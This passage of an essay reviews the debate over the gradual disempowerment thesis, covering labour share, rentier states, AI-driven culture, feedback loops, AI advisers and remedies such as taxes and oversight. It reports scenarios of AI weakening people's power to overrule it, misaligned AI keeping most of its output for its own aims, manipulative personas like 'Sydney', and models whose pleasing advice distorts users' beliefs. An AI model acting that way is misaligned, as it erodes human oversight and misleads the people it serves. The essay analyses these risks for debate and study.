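In the last column, workers can buy more than they do today but have far less influence on what the economy produces. A falling labour share therefore doesn't always reduce wages. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that labour's share in twelve industrialised economies is above the level that would maximise wages, so technology that lowered it would raise pay. This result assumes competitive markets, and it has a limit, because wages fall to zero if labour's share does.

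The table also shows that the power workers lose goes to the owners, who are people too. This weakens the argument for total disempowerment. Tom Davidson makes this objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He expects people to keep owning capital, with AI investing it for them, and adds that governments could tax whatever AI systems earned for themselves.

Kulveit replied that savers may not know what to buy while technology is transforming the economy. He also pointed out that property and taxes depend on a state to enforce them, so people without wages would have more to lose if the state stopped protecting them. Unlike a worker whose savings are stolen, a pensioner who loses her pension may be unable to earn the money back.

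Another supporter of the thesis noted that most people in the United States and Canada could not legally invest in OpenAI or Anthropic at the time. A critic answered that the same rules would keep out most AI systems. Such rules would help the few people allowed to invest, which supports Davidson's view that wealth would end up with a small group.

### Governments that can do without taxpayers

A government has reason to listen to the people who pay its taxes, staff its offices and fight its wars, because those people can refuse. If it could tax AI companies instead and use machines as officials and soldiers, it would have less to fear from a strike or a mutiny.

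Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a *rentier state*, which lives on income from oil or other natural resources and hardly needs to tax its citizens' work. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes the same comparison, but wrongly claims that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Both governments have spent oil money on public jobs and services, so their citizens can be fairly comfortable even though they have little say in how the country is run.

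Political scientists disagree about whether oil causes this. Michael Ross, in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), compared 113 countries and found that those relying on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over much longer periods and reported in 2011 that growing reliance on resources did not generally make a country more authoritarian. Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied in 2014 that the harm began around the end of the 1970s, after governments had taken control of oil income from foreign companies.

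Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. The evidence therefore gives more reason to worry about countries where citizens already have little power than about established democracies. But the comparison with oil may understate the danger from AI, because even an oil-rich government needs loyal soldiers and officials.

Arbel and colleagues expect people to keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit doubts that this formal power will continue to give people real power. He observes that the British government still acts in the King's name, although the King decides very little. A reader objected that English kings did not lose their power quietly. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I after a civil war, and James II lost his throne in a revolution. This history shows that an office can outlast its power, but it offers little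 support for the idea that rulers would not notice they were losing it.

### Ideas that no longer need human hosts

The argument about culture applies natural selection to ideas and customs, which spread when people copy them. An idea that badly harms the people who hold it tends to disappear with them. The Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy, had several thousand members in nineteenth-century America and have almost none today.

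Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could remove this limit. If machines write, choose and pass on most texts, an idea can spread even if it is useless or harmful to people. For example, a human community that acted on the idea that farmland should make way for data centres would starve, but a network of machines could keep spreading the idea because it doesn't need food.

*Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) describes how AI could replace people in culture by producing stories and music, selecting what each person sees, and taking the place of the friends or teachers with whom people work out what they believe. Sahoo considers culture the most dangerous of the three systems because it shapes the standards by which people judge it. People whose values have changed may not notice a loss the way workers notice losing their jobs, because they may just feel that they want different things.

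Sahoo's example is "Sydney", a moody and manipulative character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Stories about Sydney spread online and could become training data, and researchers later got other companies' models to imitate it. Sahoo attributes the spread to AI training rather than to people. But users had coaxed the character out and journalists had written about it, so many people also helped spread it.

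Davidson thinks people would keep control of culture as long as they had the money, because producers would have to sell them what they liked. He expects people harmed by addictive content to lose status, and others to copy those who were visibly doing well. Kulveit replies that culture helps create what people like. He says that anonymous social media accounts run by people with very little money already influence one of the richest men in the world. His example shows that money does not guarantee control over ideas, but both the influencers and the person they influence are human.

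### Drift without a collective mind

Kulveit and colleagues think that if people lose influence over the economy, the state or culture, they could lose influence over the other two as well. Companies that need few workers could spend more on lobbying for looser laws, which would speed up automation. A culture dominated by AI could make it seem sensible to hand over more power.

How far this goes depends on how much each loss of influence causes further losses. Suppose people lose 10 points of influence over the economy, and as a result lose 5 points in politics, then 2.5 in culture, and so on. The losses would never total more than 20 points. If each loss caused another just as large, they would continue until people had no influence left. Kulveit and colleagues do not estimate which case is closer to reality. Davidson asks why systems that serve people now wouldn't keep one another doing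 so.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that the theory includes only the feedback that makes things worse and leaves out protest, political movements and refusal to use the technology. He expects disruption to come partly from people's beliefs about AI, much as a rumour can ruin a sound bank if enough customers withdraw their money. He calls a sudden break of this kind a *social singularity*, and thinks the mere expectation of very powerful AI could cause one.

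This is a good reason to doubt a smooth decline, but not to assume that people would win. Strikes work because employers need the strikers. If people wait to resist until almost nobody needs them, they will have lost much of the power that made earlier protests succeed.

The argument doesn't require the economy or the state to want anything. Suppose one city spends its money on schools and parks, and another on power stations for data centres. Today the first may grow faster because skilled workers like living there. If companies come to need electricity more than workers, the second will grow faster and others will copy it. Serving residents was a goal partly because competition favoured cities that did it. As that advantage shrinks, cities would neglect residents without anyone intending it.

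Kulveit and colleagues nevertheless call states "self-serving entities" and refer to their "institutional interests". In the discussion of Davidson's post, Kulveit went further, calling states and large corporations "superagents" and saying that the person nominally in charge is often more like a servant. He assumes that an institution's AI systems will be aligned with the institution rather than with its leaders.

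A state may well be a group agent, but that does not show that each of its departments has interests apart from those of its staff. For example, a ministry may seek a bigger budget because its officials want promotion. AI officials would not need promotion, so a ministry run by them might stop seeking a bigger budget unless someone trained them to pursue one. In that case, the goal could be represented inside the AI systems, where outsiders could at least try to find and change it.

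### Misaligned AI or a few powerful people?

Davidson thinks the most convincing versions of gradual disempowerment are really about misaligned AI or about a few people ending up with most of the power. He accepts that everyone could lose control even if developers solved alignment, but guesses that this is about ten times less likely than either of the other two dangers. He reasons that the leaders of the United States, China and the top AI companies are few enough to make a deal, and would have strong reason to do so if they were about to lose control themselves.

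Kulveit answers that calling an AI "aligned" leaves open whom it serves. If a government's systems obey the president personally, the country moves towards dictatorship, and Kulveit expects other parts of the state to resist. If the systems serve the state as a whole, people in high office may end up approving decisions they no longer make. Davidson asks why those people would not notice and change the systems' instructions. He also wonders why an AI that served the state would ignore the state's official duty to protect its citizens.

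Another supporter of the thesis suggested that leaders might notice and go ahead anyway. A leader could accept a deal that made him rich and powerful for a hundred years and then let an AI do as it pleased with everything he owned. The more people took such deals, the harder it would be for anyone more patient to compete.

Davidson also built the best case he could for the other side. He imagined AI systems that do not try to seize power but keep most of what they produce for their own aims. People have to use these systems to stay competitive, even though they get less than 1% of the value. They gradually adopt beliefs that justify the arrangement, and companies stop selling AI that criticises it. Davidson found this story coherent but unlikely, partly because millions of AI researchers could work on fixing the misalignment in the meantime.

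Davidson makes the stronger case about humanity's complete disempowerment, since neither Kulveit nor the other defenders gave a convincing account of how the last powerful people would lose control of aligned AI. Whether the machines served a dozen people or nobody would matter little to everyone else, but it would affect the remedy, because leaders would want to fix the problem if it threatened their power but not if they gained from it.

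The thesis also assumes that institutions already serve people fairly well. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 American policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and found that average citizens had little influence when economic elites or organised interests disagreed with them. If they are right, people have less influence to lose than Kulveit and colleagues suggest, and perhaps less power to prevent its loss.

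### Would AI advisers warn us?

Like Carl Shulman in the debate over the production web, Davidson expects honest AI advisers to warn leaders in time. A defender of the thesis replied that political leaders already appoint bad advisers when better ones are available. Davidson accepted that AI advisers might warn people that they were about to die, but fail to warn them that they were heading for a much worse future than they could have had.

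There is some evidence on which advice people like. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that might leave users with false beliefs, replace their moral judgements, or lead them to act against their own values. Some users, for instance, had Claude write all their romantic messages and appeared to send them unchanged. (Two of the researchers, Douglas and Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.)

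Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the mix of users giving ratings may have changed. Users also rated these cases more favorably than average. A company that trains its models on such ratings could end up with models whose advice people enjoy but later regret trusting.

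The study measured individuals, and mostly potential rather than actual harm, so it cannot show whether institutions need people less than they used to. Sharma and colleagues suggest a link: teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone, even when the teams' output fits human values less well.

Good advice may also carry a risk. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models a person who relies on an AI adviser and becomes less able to manage without it, although her goals stay the same. Suppose she could score 70 by her own standards before using the adviser. With it she scores 90, but after some years she would score only 40 alone. She is better off for now, but she has much more to lose if the adviser's owner changes it.

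*The Veto Variable* (2026) raises a similar worry without any competition between institutions. It considers a single AI with a correctly specified goal of increasing human welfare. People sometimes overrule the AI and block a plan that would have helped them. Because their power to overrule it can reduce their welfare, the AI has a reason to weaken that power, even though its goal is to help them. Both models are theoretical, and neither shows how strong the effect would be in practice, but they suggest that an adviser can be helpful without helping people stay in charge.

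### Keeping the means to take back control

Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to measure human influence, and governments to tax income from AI and require human oversight of important decisions. They also suggest AI delegates to represent individual citizens, who could then keep up with institutions that use AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that researchers still lack a formal definition of gradual disempowerment, which makes it hard to know what to measure. The same problem affects armed forces, which may not notice that commanders are losing control until they have already lost it.

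Sahoo proposes an index for culture that would combine four things: how much of it people make, how much of it people select, how often they deal with other people instead of AI, and how diverse AI-made culture is. A sharp fall in any of these within a year would trigger an official review. But if the limit were five points a year, a fall of four points every year for ten years would add up to 40 points without triggering a review. Sahoo's separate warning thresholds could catch such a decline if they were set well.

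Citizens chosen by lot would set binding rules for AI in culture, and new types of product would need approval before release. This might stop some harmful products, but it would also give officials a say over which kinds of culture people may see. A government that no longer needed its citizens could abuse that power.

Taxes have a similar weakness. A token tax, charged on the pieces of text that AI models process, could fund payments to people who lose their jobs, but a government could later cancel those payments. Davidson suggests that the state instead give everyone capital and let them spend only what it earns. A $500,000 grant earning 4% a year would provide $20,000 annually without parliament having to vote on it each time. Recipients would still need courts to protect their capital, but taking people's property is usually harder than cutting a benefit.

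Davidson warns against keeping people in charge of every decision, since a well-aligned AI might decide better. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes dependence on AI from permanent disempowerment, which also requires that people lose any realistic way to regain their influence. A tax office could therefore let AI do most of its work, provided it kept enough trained staff to run the essential services without AI. It could test this by switching the AI off for a week each year.
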